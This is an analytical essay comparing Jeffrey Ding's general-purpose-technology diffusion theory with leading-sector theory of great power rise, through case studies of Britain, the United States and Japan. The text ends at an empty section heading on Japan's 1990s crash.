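# Jeffrey Ding's GPT diffusion theory and the leading-sector theory of great power rise

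## Two explanations of how technology changes which economy leads

Britain became the most productive of the large economies in the early nineteenth century, and the United States overtook it before the First World War. Both changes came during industrial revolutions, periods of unusually disruptive invention. Scholars have long connected the inventions with the change of leader, but few have worked out how one causes the other. Several countries usually have access to the same new technology, but only one pulls ahead.

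In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares two explanations of how technology changes which economy leads. According to the older one, leading-sector theory, the leader is the country that dominates innovation in new, fast-growing industries and collects the monopoly profits. These industries, called leading sectors, grow out of new technologies, as cotton textiles did in the 1780s. Ding's alternative is GPT diffusion theory. In this report, GPT means general-purpose technology, which is a technology that keeps improving, can be used in most industries and prompts complementary inventions, as electricity did. Ding argues that the leader is the great power that spreads a GPT most effectively across its own industries. In a 2024 interview with ITIF, a Washington think tank, he described a decades-long contest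 to get frontier advances into small and medium-sized businesses in places like Iowa.

Both theories are about economic power transitions, in which one great power sustains much faster growth than its rivals and takes the lead in productivity. The usual measure of productivity is total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021), the Oxford thesis that preceded the book, compares only countries that are both large and efficient. This excludes Australia, which led the world in output per hour of work before the First World War but had only 1.6 million people in 1870, four percent of the American population. It also excludes China, which had the largest total output of any country during the first industrial revolution but spent most of it supporting a large, poor population.

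### Leading-sector theory

The American economist Walt Rostow listed the industries in order: cotton textiles, then railroads and iron, then steel, chemicals and electricity, then automobiles. Each grew rapidly when it was new and, in Rostow's account, drove growth in the rest of the economy. In 2024 the IMF published a review of Ding's book that credits historians such as Paul Kennedy, author of *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, with popularizing the theory.

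The reasoning about profits comes from the economist Raymond Vernon's model of trade, known as the product cycle. A firm invents a product and sells it at home, at first without competitors. When the home market is saturated, it exports. Foreign firms then learn to make the product, manufacturing becomes routine and moves abroad, and the inventor's monopoly profits disappear. In *U.S. Power and the Multinational Corporation* (1975), the political scientist Robert Gilpin applied this cycle to nations, arguing that a country can also get rich by being first but has only a short time to do so.

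George Modelski and William R. Thompson tied the idea to world leadership in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). In a passage that Ding quotes, a single country "literally dominates the leading sector" while that industry is growing fast, and takes most of the early profit. Reuveny and Thompson (2008), in *Uneven Economic Growth and the World Economy's North–South Stratification*, set out the full cycle, which has two waves of roughly fifty years each. During the first, one country rises on a cluster of radical innovations, the uneven growth upsets relations among the strongest states, and, at least between 1494 and 1945, a global war follows. The winner owes its position largely to its technological lead, and monopoly profits pay for armed forces that can act across the world. During the second wave, competitors adopt the innovations, the leader's advantage shrinks, and the next leader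 begins to rise. Thompson, in *The Lead Economy Sequence in World Politics*, traces the chain of lead economies back a thousand years to Sung China.

Thompson's 1990 article, *Long waves, technological innovation, and relative decline*, tried to support the leading-sector theory with statistics. He tracked the growth of leading sectors from 1760 to 1985, using ten indicators proposed by Rostow and adding two of his own, for semiconductors and jet airframes, from the 1950s on. He then compared the output of these industries with the growth of the leading economies. Thompson also argued that a leading sector may stimulate economic growth most in its early phase, while the sector itself is expanding fast, and this is the claim about timing that Ding attacks most directly.

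Gilpin uses much the same list of industries but does not tie them to fifty-year cycles. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) and a 1996 article, he attributed decline to institutions. He argued that a political and economic system that suits one era's technology is likely to be unsuited to the next era's, and that powerful interests in the old leader resist change. Challengers without those interests can borrow the leader's inventions and overtake it. Ding objects that this explanation implies more catching up than actually occurs, since many poor countries fall further behind and some rich ones extend their lead.

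Gilpin and Ding both give diffusion a large role, but they mean different things by it. Gilpin means the spread of technology from the leading country to others, which in his account ends the leader's advantage. Ding means the spread of a technology through the industries of a single economy, which he sees as the source of the advantage. A country could lose its monopoly on a technology through the first kind of diffusion and still pull ahead through the second, if its own farms, shops and factories put the technology to better use.

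In 2001 Rafael Reuveny and Thompson tested two links in the leading-sector chain, from technological change in the lead economy to that economy's growth, and from there to world growth. They found support for both, and later wrote that American technological change had driven American growth and that the two together had driven world growth. But this finding doesn't separate the two theories. If national growth follows a rise in computer output, the cause may be the profits of computer makers, or it may be the thousands of other firms that bought the computers. Several of the sectors on the school's list, including steam engines, electrification and computers, are also GPTs, so either theory would predict the correlation. Modelski and Thompson conceded in 1996 that they could not yet measure how far their chosen sectors were responsible for the leaders' wealth.

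The school later studied diffusion, but between countries. The 2008 article uses series going back to 1870 and finds that innovation in the lead economy has helped other rich countries far more than poor ones. It reproduces an estimate that new technology accounted for 32 to 40 percent of manufacturing output in Britain in 1830, against 6 to 10 percent in other developed countries. By 1913 the figures were 72 to 80 percent for Britain and 55 to 65 percent for the others, so rich rivals had mostly caught up. Because the estimate groups those rivals together, it can't show whether the United States had gone further than the rest. In *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, Thompson later added changes in energy supply to the theory and saw no need to give up its emphasis on lead economies and leading sectors. He was revising his own programme, before Ding's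 work appeared.

### Diffusion as the source of the lead

Ding took the concept of a general-purpose technology (GPT) from economists, chiefly Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who called such technologies "engines of growth" in 1995. Electricity shows why the growth takes so long. The first dynamo fit for industrial use appeared in the 1870s. Factories then ran all their machines from one central steam engine through shafts and belts, and an owner who merely replaced the engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor, which let engineers redesign the whole plant. These changes required steam turbines, central power stations and workers with new skills. American manufacturing productivity felt the main effect in the 1920s, about five decades after the dynamo.

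The delay also has an economic cause. In a shorter paper with the same title as the thesis, Ding (2021) points out that each industry using a GPT is unsure where the technology is heading and benefits from complementary inventions made in other industries. Each would therefore prefer that the others pay to adapt the technology, so, left to themselves, they all invest less in adapting it than would be good for them as a group.

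Ding derives three predictions from this that conflict with leading-sector theory. One is about when a new technology does most to separate rival economies. Leading-sector theorists expect this to happen early in the technology's life, before foreigners copy it. Ding expects it to happen late, when the technology is becoming a routine part of many industries, a stage at which Modelski and Thompson thought its effect was already over.

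The theories also differ on which kind of advantage matters. Leading-sector theorists look for a country that innovates first and keeps the profits, while Ding expects the main industrial powers to be close together in innovation and far apart in adoption. Electric power fits his description well. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884. By 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as the next country, and by 1913 it had more than twice the generating capacity in alternating current. Ding gives these figures as totals, which favors large countries, and the United States had roughly one and a half times Germany's population in 1913. Size alone wouldn't produce a tenfold gap in tramways, but a theory about how thoroughly an economy adopts a technology should be tested with figures per head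 or per unit of output.

The remaining prediction is about breadth. Leading-sector theorists expect a few new industries to account for most of the growth that separates the leader from its rivals, while Ding expects the growth to be spread over many. The economist Arnold Harberger compared the two patterns to mushrooms, which pop up here and there, and yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise. Some arithmetic shows what is at stake. A country's productivity growth is roughly the sum, over all its sectors, of each sector's share of output multiplied by that sector's productivity growth:

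aggregate growth ≈ Σ (share of output × growth in the sector)

In an example with invented numbers, country A has a new industry that makes up 5 percent of output and whose productivity grows by 8 percent a year. This adds 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 percentage points, to national productivity growth. Country B has no such industry, but a GPT raises productivity growth by 1 percentage point in sectors that make up 80 percent of its economy, which adds 0.80 × 1, or 0.8 points. If these shares stay constant for thirty years, the new industry raises A's national productivity by about 13 percent, and the GPT raises B's by about 27 percent. To match B, A's industry would need productivity growth of 16 percent a year or twice its share of output.

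A leading-sector theorist can answer that new industries also stimulate the rest of the economy. Rostow thought so, and Thompson and others associate leading sectors with broad spillovers. Suppose A's new industry also raises productivity growth in the other 95 percent of the economy by half a point. A then gains another 0.475 points, for a total of 0.875, slightly more than B. So this arithmetic can't settle the question without evidence on how large the spillovers were. If foreign customers benefit from cheap cloth or cheap chips as much as domestic customers do, the spillovers also give the innovating country no lead over its rivals. For the leading-sector theory to hold, the spillovers must stay in the innovating country and depend on its dominance of the industry.

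Different institutions also matter in the two theories. In leading-sector theory, a country that wants to monopolize a new industry needs outstanding scientists, research laboratories and a government or business structure suited to that industry. Germany's mastery of synthetic dyes is the standard example. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who has written in this tradition, argued in 2001 that a decentralized state is better at finding the right formula for new technologies. Herbert Kitschelt thought the best structure depended on the technology, and that heavy state support suited nuclear power and aircraft. Ding emphasizes what he calls GPT skill infrastructure, the education, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a GPT. In chemicals, for example, he advises counting chemical engineers instead of chemists. Ordinary engineers adapt the technology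 to each industry. Because they share a discipline, they also carry knowledge between the industries that use the technology and the one that makes it, which eases the problem of underinvestment.

### How Ding tests the two theories

The evidence comes mainly from historical case studies, which Ding examines in two ways. In a congruence test, he works out beforehand what each theory implies for a particular country and period, then checks this against the historical record. In process tracing, he checks whether the steps linking a supposed cause to its effect all happened, and in the right order. Order alone can rule out a cause. In her study of social revolutions, Theda Skocpol rejected ideological vanguard movements as an important cause because they emerged only after the major revolts had begun. Similarly, a technology that spread only after a country had taken the lead can't have caused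 that lead.

Ding chose the cases by asking whether a technological revolution occurred and whether a new leader emerged. Both happened in Britain's rise from 1780 to 1840 and America's from 1870 to 1914, making them typical cases, which are well suited to studying how a cause produces its effect. Japan's challenge to the United States from 1960 to 2000 is a deviant case because Japan did not take the lead despite a technological revolution. It matters because many observers at the time expected Japan to win, given its electronics and semiconductors. Ding excluded the Dutch Republic's overtaking of Portugal in the seventeenth century, which involved no comparable burst of technology. He also excluded the Soviet Union, which led the United States in none of the candidate technologies and so could not help distinguish between the two theories.

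All three cases should suit leading-sector theory, since its supporters developed it largely to explain them. The Second Industrial Revolution is an especially hard test for Ding's theory because steel, chemicals and electrical equipment are classic examples of leading sectors. Electricity, the best-known GPT of the period, also spread too late to explain an American lead before 1914, so Ding has to explain that lead with another technology, machine tools.

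Choosing cases by their outcome is a well-known fault in social science. Ding's defence is that he wants to explain how technological revolutions produce new leaders when they do, not estimate how often they do. That is fair, but it means the two typical cases can't show how often a country spreads a GPT widely and still fails to take the lead. A more awkward problem is that Ding tests the theory on the same cases he drew it from. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he had started with the historical cases in search of lessons for the present and found that they all went against the standard explanation. The published book adds a statistical chapter on software engineering skills and computerization in a broader set of countries. Two of the reviewers in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, value this chapter as a check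 on whether the argument holds beyond the great powers.

Ding considers two other general explanations in each case. The first is that foreign threats push governments to build the institutions that technology requires. Vernon Ruttan even argued that GPTs need war, or the threat of a major war, to develop. Ding replies that a threat may explain why a government acts but not why it picks the right institutions, and he notes that Germany's vocational training system survived defeat in two world wars with little change. The second is "varieties of capitalism", a framework associated with Peter Hall and David Soskice. They expect liberal market economies, such as the United States, to excel at radical innovation and coordinated ones, such as Germany and Japan, to excel at gradual improvement. Either type could plausibly be better at spreading a GPT, since workers with general skills move easily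 between industries in liberal economies, while close ties among firms help knowledge travel in coordinated ones.

### Which technologies count

Comparing the two theories requires identifying which technologies are GPTs and which industries are leading sectors. Ding begins with the candidates on which most earlier studies agree and applies definitions to settle disputed cases. For instance, some lists of GPTs include the automobile, but he excludes it because it lacks a variety of uses. He checks leading sectors against industry growth rates and GPTs against studies of patents. A technology such as electricity can be a candidate for both categories, and historical evidence must then show which path it followed.

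Ding relies on lists of general-purpose technologies (GPTs) that differ widely. In 2008 the economic historian Alexander Field compared eleven studies of GPTs and found 26 technologies on at least one list but only three on all eleven: steam, electricity and information technology. Lists of leading sectors agree no better. Ding compared five major texts covering the three industrial revolutions and found fifteen sectors on at least one list but only cotton textiles and chemicals on all five.

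Field also doubted that a focus on GPTs captures the inventions that matter most. The cotton gin and the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertilizer, each had one main purpose and changed the world. Ding answers that inventions like these solve an obvious problem almost at once, so all the advanced countries can adopt them quickly and none gains a lasting edge. This is a reasonable answer if the question is relative position, but less so if it is growth in general. In 2014, Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou argued that several GPTs, each at a different stage of its life cycle, may be affecting growth at the same time. Ding accepts the point and tries to date the contribution of each. The dates must be accurate, because a slow effect from an old technology can easily be mistaken for a quick effect from a new one.

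Drezner argues in the 2025 roundtable that the theory works only in retrospect. If nobody can recognize a GPT until it has transformed the economy, he says, the contrast with leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference" for anyone making decisions now. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen also ask there whether GPTs can always be identified in advance. Ding admits that nobody can forecast them precisely, but points to a measure Sergio Petralia devised in 2020. Petralia gathers the patents whose text uses a given technology's vocabulary and counts the technological classes they fall into, treating a technology as more general if its patents span more classes.

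This partly answers Drezner. Patents appear long before any effect on national productivity, so researchers can use the measure to rank current candidates, including artificial intelligence, without waiting decades. But it counts inventions, and Ding's central argument is that invention doesn't guarantee widespread adoption. A technology might appear in hundreds of patent classes even though most firms don't use it.

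Hindsight causes a subtler problem in the historical cases. Ding starts with several candidate GPTs in each period and drops those that spread too late, as he does with electricity before 1914, so his theory has more than one chance to fit the outcome. Leading-sector theorists have at least as much freedom, with fifteen industries to choose from. The case for choosing machine tools over electricity therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that machine tools spread in time, and that they spread further in the United States than in Britain or Germany.

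## Britain from 1780 to 1840 and the United States from 1870 to 1914

### Cotton and iron in Britain

Leading-sector theorists usually begin with cotton. The spinning jenny and the water frame, both invented in the 1760s, made yarn far cheaper to spin, and British cotton output grew by 2,200 percent between 1770 and 1815. Cotton's share of Britain's major exports rose from 1 percent in 1750 to almost 40 percent in 1801. Modelski and Thompson treat iron as the second leading sector of the period and date the fastest growth of both industries to the 1780s.

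Ding objects that British industry as a whole sped up a generation later. The economic historians David Greasley and Les Oxley studied the output of 26 industries that made up about 60 percent of industrial production. They found that the main upswing came after 1815, when trend growth rose from 2 percent a year to a peak of 3.8 percent by 1825. Cotton's growth had been slowing since the 1780s, while iron's was still climbing towards a peak of about 5.3 percent in the 1840s. Output can rise simply because more people are working, but productivity comparisons point to a similar date. Britain's productivity began to outpace that of France and the Netherlands by a wide margin in the 1820s.

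This timing counts against Modelski and Thompson, who expected an early effect. It is weaker evidence against cotton's importance, because cotton's share of the economy was still rising. Cotton made up about 1 percent of industrial production in 1770 and 8 percent in 1815, and it grew faster than industry as a whole until 1860. Growth of 10 percent a year adds only 0.1 points to industrial growth when cotton is 1 percent of production, while growth of 4 percent adds 0.3 points when it is 8 percent. Cotton may therefore have contributed most after its own growth had slowed, though 0.3 points is still a small part of 3.8. Between 1800 and 1860 cotton accounted for 43 percent of the increase in the value of exports but only 8 percent of the increase in national income.

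Ding attributes Britain's rise to mechanization, the spread of iron machinery through many industries. The first precision tools for shaping metal, such as John Wilkinson's boring mill of 1774, stayed fairly crude until about 1815. Engineers improved and standardized them over the next two decades, and mechanical engineering's share of British patents rose from 18 percent in the 1780s to 34 percent in the 1830s. The steam engine spread too late to explain Britain's rise. Manchester had only about 32 steam engines in 1800, and steam did little for national productivity until at least the 1830s.

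Britain also dominated invention less than its reputation suggests. The Jacquard loom and the Leblanc process for making soda were French, and France was the world's centre of science until the 1830s. Iron did not bring in large profits from abroad either, since its share of British manufacturing exports fell from 11 percent in the mid-1790s to 2 percent twenty years later. Ding argues that Britain's advantage lay in its ordinary workshops. French visitors in 1786 admired the cast iron in British machinery and called ironworking one of the trades in which France was most deficient. The historian Peter Mathias observed that show-piece machines reached the Continent quickly, while good average technology did not. This testimony is credible, but Ding has no figures comparing how many machines British and French firms used.

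Estimates of how widely productivity grew within Britain differ greatly, mostly because they use different figures for total national productivity growth. In 1981 Deirdre McCloskey calculated the productivity gains between 1780 and 1860 in agriculture and the modernized industries (textiles, iron and transport) and subtracted them from the national total. This left 46 percent of the total for all other sectors. In 1985 Nicholas Crafts repeated the calculation with the same gains for the modernized industries but a national total about two fifths smaller, which left only 10 percent. He later conceded that the other sectors might have advanced more than he had allowed.

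Peter Temin used trade to test whether British growth was broad or narrow. If British makers of glass, hardware and arms had stagnated while cotton advanced, Britain should have ended up importing those goods. Instead it exported them, and other manufactured exports kept pace with cotton through the first half of the nineteenth century. Temin's result makes the narrow view hard to defend, but Ding accepts that broad growth could have come from something other than machinery, such as better finance. He therefore uses patents to link growth to machinery. Mechanical technology accounts for almost half of British patents between 1711 and 1850, while the textile industry, the largest single source, accounts for 15 percent. But a new spinning machine would belong in both groups, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

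France had much better elite technical schools than Britain. The École Polytechnique opened in 1794 and trained first-rate engineers, but into the 1830s only a third of its graduates entered the private sector. England had only two universities until 1826, and most British engineers did not attend university. They learned through apprenticeship and later through mechanics' institutes, which taught science and technical subjects to working people and numbered about 700 in Britain by 1850. The contrast with France is weaker below the elite level, because the écoles d'arts et métiers, a middle tier of technical schools, had trained almost all of France's mechanical engineers by the 1860s.

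Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr compiled a database of 759 British engineers and mechanics, many of whom improved and installed other people's inventions. In his 2024 book, Ding uses it to calculate that two thirds of those in mechanical fields shared their knowledge or joined societies, compared with less than a tenth of those in textiles. This fits his claim that mechanics carried knowledge from one industry to another. But the database includes only people whose careers somebody thought worth recording, so it is a poor guide to ordinary mechanics. It also covers only Britain, so it can't show that French mechanics were more secretive.

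Many of the engineering associations appeared in the 1820s, when the surge in output was already under way, which is another reason to doubt that they caused it. They may have kept it going, but apprenticeship, which some economists think was unusually flexible in eighteenth-century Britain, is more likely to have started it. War is a less likely cause than apprenticeship. The government bought 17 percent of British iron in 1805, but the war also depressed civilian demand, and France was fighting too.

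### The industries that Germany led

The United States overtook Britain in productivity around 1900. Leading-sector theorists attribute Britain's decline to the rise of new industries, chiefly chemicals, electrical equipment and steel, in which American and German firms took the lead. Many treat Germany as the main example. German companies were the first to build chemical production on scientific research, and in 1913 they made 140,000 tons of dyestuffs, over 85 percent of the world's supply.

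Yet Germany, the clearest case of dominance in a new industry, did not pass Britain in productivity before the First World War, although it narrowed the gap. The United States did pass Britain, even though it had only seven dyemakers as late as 1914 and about half of Britain's share of world chemical exports.

Ding argues that chemistry had its largest effect later and elsewhere, when chemical methods spread through oil refining, food processing, glass and metals. In the 1920s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology taught chemical engineering as a set of "unit operations", basic steps such as condensing and crystallizing that many industries share. An engineer who learned these steps could apply them in a refinery or a sugar works. German firms kept chemists and mechanical engineers in separate roles, and German universities did not make chemical engineering a distinct subject until after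 the Second World War.

Electricity spread late in American factories. Electric motors provided less than 5 percent of installed horsepower in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 55 percent in 1919. Sergio Petralia compared American counties and found that having more electrical patents did not make a county grow significantly faster until after 1914. Cars came later still. The country had 8,000 cars in 1900, and Ford installed its moving assembly line in 1913.

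Steel fits the leading-sector theory better. American output rose from a fifth of Britain's in 1871 to 4.6 times Britain's in 1912, and both the United States and Germany overtook Britain in the early 1890s, about when the theory requires. Ding replies that tonnage is misleading. British firms pioneered many of the new processes and concentrated on expensive open-hearth steel, while Germany dumped cheap steel abroad, some of it sold to British firms that improved and re-exported it. This is a good answer for Germany but a weak one for the United States. There, Ding argues instead that profits from foreign customers can't have contributed much, because foreign trade provided only 8 percent of American national income in 1913, against 26 percent in Britain. Cheap steel may still have helped American builders, railroads and machine makers, but that would be a benefit from using steel widely,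 which is closer to Ding's theory than to Modelski and Thompson's.

### Machine tools and interchangeable parts

A machine tool is a powered machine for cutting or shaping metal, such as a lathe. In the American system of manufactures, a factory set up a series of these tools, each for a single operation, and passed every part through them in order. The parts came out so nearly alike that workers could assemble a clock or a rifle with little hand filing. Historians call this interchangeable manufacture. Few factories achieved perfect interchangeability in the mid-1800s, but greater uniformity was enough to make mass production possible.

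Ding considers machine tools the decisive GPT. The turret lathe dates from 1845 and the universal milling machine from 1861, years before the first industrial dynamo. According to the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, machine tools spread because makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars all needed to cut metal accurately, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next. He dated the large influx of new tools into American industry to about 1880. The number of workers in a position to use them rose from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910, while the population only quadrupled.

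The toolmaking industry remained small. In 1914 its 409 firms had a combined output of $31.5 million, about a sixteenth of the value of the cars made that year. In Ding's account its size doesn't matter, because the gains went to the industries that bought the tools.

British tools were better made than American ones throughout the period, and German builders were ahead in some kinds of machinery. But British engineers who toured American workshops in the 1850s found machines built for single operations in almost every branch of industry, and warned that their widespread use was the real threat to Britain's position. By 1907 American industry used more than twice as much horsepower per hour worked as British industry, and about 2.8 times as much as German industry.

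Unlike Ding's totals for tramways and generating capacity, these figures adjust for the size of each country. But they include all kinds of power, including power for rolling mills and pumps as well as for machine tools such as lathes. The first direct comparison of machine tools in the United States and Germany, from 1930, shows a much smaller gap. German manufacturers had 10 percent fewer tools per worker, although the difference was wider for the tools most important to mass production.

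### How widely American productivity grew

Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer estimated how much each American sector added to growth in total factor productivity. Between 1899 and 1909, 29 percent of that growth came from the "great inventions", a group of sectors based on electricity, chemicals, the internal combustion engine and modern communications. This result covers the right period and counts against a purely leading-sector account, since over 70 percent of the growth came from elsewhere. They also found that total factor productivity grew by an average of at least 1 percent a year in 33 of 38 sectors from 1899 to 1941. This is weak evidence about America's rise, since most of those years came after 1914 and include the decade when factories gained most from electricity.

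The 70 percent did not necessarily come from machine tools. Manufacturing produced less than a quarter of American national income, and only some manufacturing industries used machine tools. Ding acknowledges this limit. He relies on the variety of products made with the new methods, from typewriters and shoes to locomotives, and on a 1930 survey that counted nearly 1.4 million metalworking machines in twenty industrial sectors. This is good evidence that the technology was general-purpose, but it doesn't establish how much growth the machines caused.

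In 1998 Stephen Broadberry, whose productivity estimates Ding uses, compared the American and British economies sector by sector. He concluded that the United States overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of agriculture and raising its relative productivity in services. American manufacturers already produced nearly twice as much per worker as British ones around 1870, and their lead changed little before 1914. If Broadberry is right, machine tools can help explain why American factories were ahead, but not why the whole economy overtook Britain when it did. Ding could point out that machine-made goods also raised productivity outside the factory. For example, McCormick's reaper, which the company made with interchangeable parts from the early 1880s, let farmers harvest with fewer hands. He would then need to show that such effects were large enough to explain how the United States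 overtook Britain.

### Engineering schools and standards

Before 1870, most American mechanical engineers learned through informal apprenticeships. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states federal land to sell, on condition that they use the proceeds to support colleges teaching agriculture and "the mechanic arts". These became known as land-grant colleges. The number of engineering schools in the country grew from six in 1862 to 126 in 1917.

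Professional bodies helped machinery and the knowledge of how to use it move between industries by promoting common standards. If every workshop cuts its screws to a different thread, a machine from one town is hard to repair in another. All firms gain from a common standard, but no single firm gains enough to pay for establishing it. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded in 1880, drew up shared specifications and encouraged firms to adopt them.

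Ding's book compares 4,459 American students of mechanical engineering in 1900 with about 2,600 British students in all of higher technical education in 1901. The United States had about 76 million people and the United Kingdom about 41.5 million, which gives 59 students per million Americans and 63 per million Britons. But the American figure covers only mechanical engineering, while the British figure covers every technical subject. If a third of the British students were studying mechanical engineering, the United States had nearly three times as many per head. The comparison supports the claim that American colleges trained more mechanical engineers, but it doesn't establish how many more, and it leaves out British apprentices. Another estimate, for 1906, gives the United States about ten times as many engineering students as Britain, or roughly five times as many per head.

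A fivefold lead in students may not explain much about factories. British visitors described the American system in the 1850s, before the Morrill Act, so the new colleges can't have created it. Around 1900 the colleges were producing only about a thousand engineers a year, in a country with well over a million potential users of machine tools. Graduates could have had a large influence by designing and rearranging production, but most of the people who ran and repaired the machines must have learned elsewhere. More engineers also don't always lead to more adoption. Between the wars Britain had more accredited chemical engineers per head than the United States but weaker results, which Ding attributes to poor links between colleges and industry.

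### Other reasons to buy machines

Some historians credit the American army, whose armouries paid for early experiments with interchangeable gun parts. Ding answers that clockmakers developed similar methods without government money, and that small arms made up less than 0.3 percent of the value added by American industry after 1850. Others credit giant corporations, but mass-production firms supplied only 10 to 20 percent of manufacturing's contribution to productivity growth, while firms working in batches or to order, including the toolmakers, produced a third of manufacturing value added between 1899 and 1909.

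Ding names natural resources, immigration and labour relations as other explanations but does not test them, because he is asking how technology changed which country led, not why Britain declined in general. He also does not test market size or scarce labour in the American case. This is a serious gap, since either could explain why American firms bought more machinery.

A machine that replaces one worker saves more money where wages are higher, and in 1962 the historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that scarce labour had pushed American manufacturers towards machinery. Of the three countries, the United States had the highest wages and Germany the lowest, and the 1907 figures for horsepower per hour worked follow the same order. Differences in technical education don't match these figures, since Germany trained many more engineers in colleges than Britain did but its industry used less power per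 hour.

Market size mattered because a special-purpose machine is worth buying only if it will make the same part many thousands of times. By 1900 the United States had nearly twice Britain's population in one market without internal tariffs. Cheap, abundant coal, ore and timber also helped by lowering the cost of building and running machines.

These advantages made machinery more profitable, but workers still had to install and maintain it. When the British government's armoury at Enfield tried to adopt American methods, the main obstacle was a shortage of workers from the engineering and machine-making trades. This supports Ding's view that a lack of skills could hold back a country that had access to the same machines. It doesn't show that skills mattered more than wages or markets in the rest of British industry.

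The best evidence for separating these causes comes from inside the United States. William Maloney and Felipe Valencia Caicedo found that counties with more engineers in 1880 were more industrialized decades later. The engineers also had a stronger effect on incomes than on patents, as Ding would expect if engineers mainly put existing technology to use. All these counties belonged to the same national market, so its size can't explain the differences between them. Local wages and resources could still explain them, and engineers may have settled where industry already had good prospects.

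## Japan's failed challenge to the United States, 1960 to 2000

Britain and the United States each led some new industries and also put new machinery to wide use, so both theories can explain their rise. The theories predict opposite results for Japan. By the late 1980s Japanese firms dominated much of consumer electronics and computer memory, so leading-sector theorists expected Japan to become the leading economy. But most Japanese businesses were slow to adopt computers, so Ding's theory predicts that Japan would not overtake the United States, and it did not. Ding treats this outcome as strong evidence against leading-sector theory but only limited support for his own, because a country can fail to overtake the leader for many reasons.

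The expectation was widespread at the time. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, the IMF's review of Ding's book, that fear of Japan gripped American policymakers in the 1980s. In a 1990 *New York Times* poll, 58 percent of Americans said Japan's economic power was a greater threat to their security than the Soviet armed forces. Thompson (1990) found that Japan's leading sectors had grown faster than America's since 1960, and named Japan as the main competitor for world leadership.

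### The industries Japan led

Japanese firms came to hold 76 percent of the world market for DRAM, the chips used as a computer's working memory. Between 1984 and 1990, American firms lost market share in 35 of 37 categories of electronics. The United States had a trade surplus with Japan in computers in 1980 but a $6 billion deficit by 1988, and in 1990 Japan passed the United States in computer production.

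For a while, Japan's whole economy seemed to be catching up. Its total factor productivity (TFP) rose from half the American level in 1955 to 95 percent of it in 1991. TFP grew by 2.4 percent a year from 1983 to 1991, but by only 0.2 percent a year for the rest of the 1990s. GDP per head fell from 81 percent of the American figure in 1990 to 73 percent in 2007.

Some political economists defend the leading-sector account by arguing that the decisive industry of the 1990s was software and chip design, in which Microsoft and Intel set the standards that other firms built on. They call this arrangement "Wintelism". American chipmakers also regained the largest share of the world semiconductor market in 1993, shortly before American productivity growth picked up. Ding answers that being home to the biggest producers doesn't guarantee the biggest benefit. Microsoft and Intel often kept their technical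 plans to themselves, which made it harder for carmakers and others to design products around the new chips. This is a fair point about the drawbacks of dominance, but it doesn't show that the profits from it were unimportant. Choosing between the two accounts requires knowing which industries the productivity growth came from.

### Making computers and using them

Ding groups computers, semiconductors and the internet as one GPT, computerization, in which computers take over tasks such as storing and managing information. Firms used mainframes for bank statements and airline bookings in the 1960s, but American productivity growth accelerated only after 1995. Japan's TFP accelerated about as much as America's in the industries that make information technology, but Japan fell far behind in the industries that use it intensively. South Korea invented less in computing than Japan but overtook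 it in computer use during the 1990s.

The gap was widest in services. Service industries that relied on information technology added just over 0.2 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth in the first half of the decade, and more than 1.2 points a year in the second half. Ding's theory requires this pattern, which a theory about chipmakers' profits doesn't explain.

The evidence that US productivity growth was spread across many industries is weaker for the years before 2000. In 2000 the economist Robert Gordon argued that, after allowing for the business cycle, productivity growth had not accelerated outside the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. Later studies found that growth was broader after 1995, and broader still after 2000. This favours Ding's theory but places part of the effect at the very end of his period.

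The Japanese figures in the services comparison are awkward for Ding's argument. The same group of industries added just over 0.6 percentage points a year to Japan's labour productivity growth in the early 1990s, about three times the American figure, and less than 0.2 points in the late 1990s. Slow adoption of computers can explain why Japan missed a boom, but it is a poor explanation for the decline of industries that had been doing well.

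### Software engineers and universities

Ding attributes the difference in computer use to the supply of software engineers. American universities made computer science a separate subject early, and they awarded more than three times as many undergraduate degrees in it in 1989 as in 1979. The University of Tokyo did not open a separate computer science department until 1991, 26 years after Stanford. Japan's main computing society revised its model curriculum in 1997 and 2007, each time following an American revision from six years earlier.

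American state governments could encourage their public universities to work with local firms. In Japan, the education ministry controlled universities centrally, and rivalries between ministries kept universities from finding other funding. This blocked partnerships with corporate laboratories, where much of the country's computing talent worked. The budget for university facilities was the same in 1992 as in 1975.

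The figures for engineers themselves are weaker evidence than they appear. Ashish Arora and colleagues estimated how many people entered each country's pool of computing workers every year, counting graduates and immigrants. The American inflow was 68 percent larger than the Japanese in 1995 and nearly three times as large in 2001. But the United States had about 2.1 times Japan's population in 1995, so it was adding roughly a fifth fewer computing workers per head just as its productivity began to accelerate. By 2001 it was adding about 30 percent more per head. The totals include hardware specialists, who may hide an American lead in software, and leave out programmers already at work. Still, the American lead per head appeared only after the boom had started, so it can't have caused the boom. The lead also came partly from immigration, which is separate from the quality of a country's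 universities.

Foreign threats are a more plausible explanation of the outcome here than in the earlier cases. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding centres of excellence in computer science in the 1960s, and these passed their skills on to other universities and to business. Ding replies that commercial demand soon outgrew military demand. In 1955, for example, demand for Bell's transistors from two telephone networks was nearly ten times that from all military projects combined. This is a good answer about transistors, but his theory depends on university departments, and the Cold War probably did help those.

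"Varieties of capitalism" explains Japan's failure less well. Its proponents expected coordinated economies such as Japan's to struggle with radical innovation, but Mark Zachary Taylor found that from 1963 to 1999 Japan ranked second to the United States in patents weighted by citations from later patents.

### The crash of the 1990s

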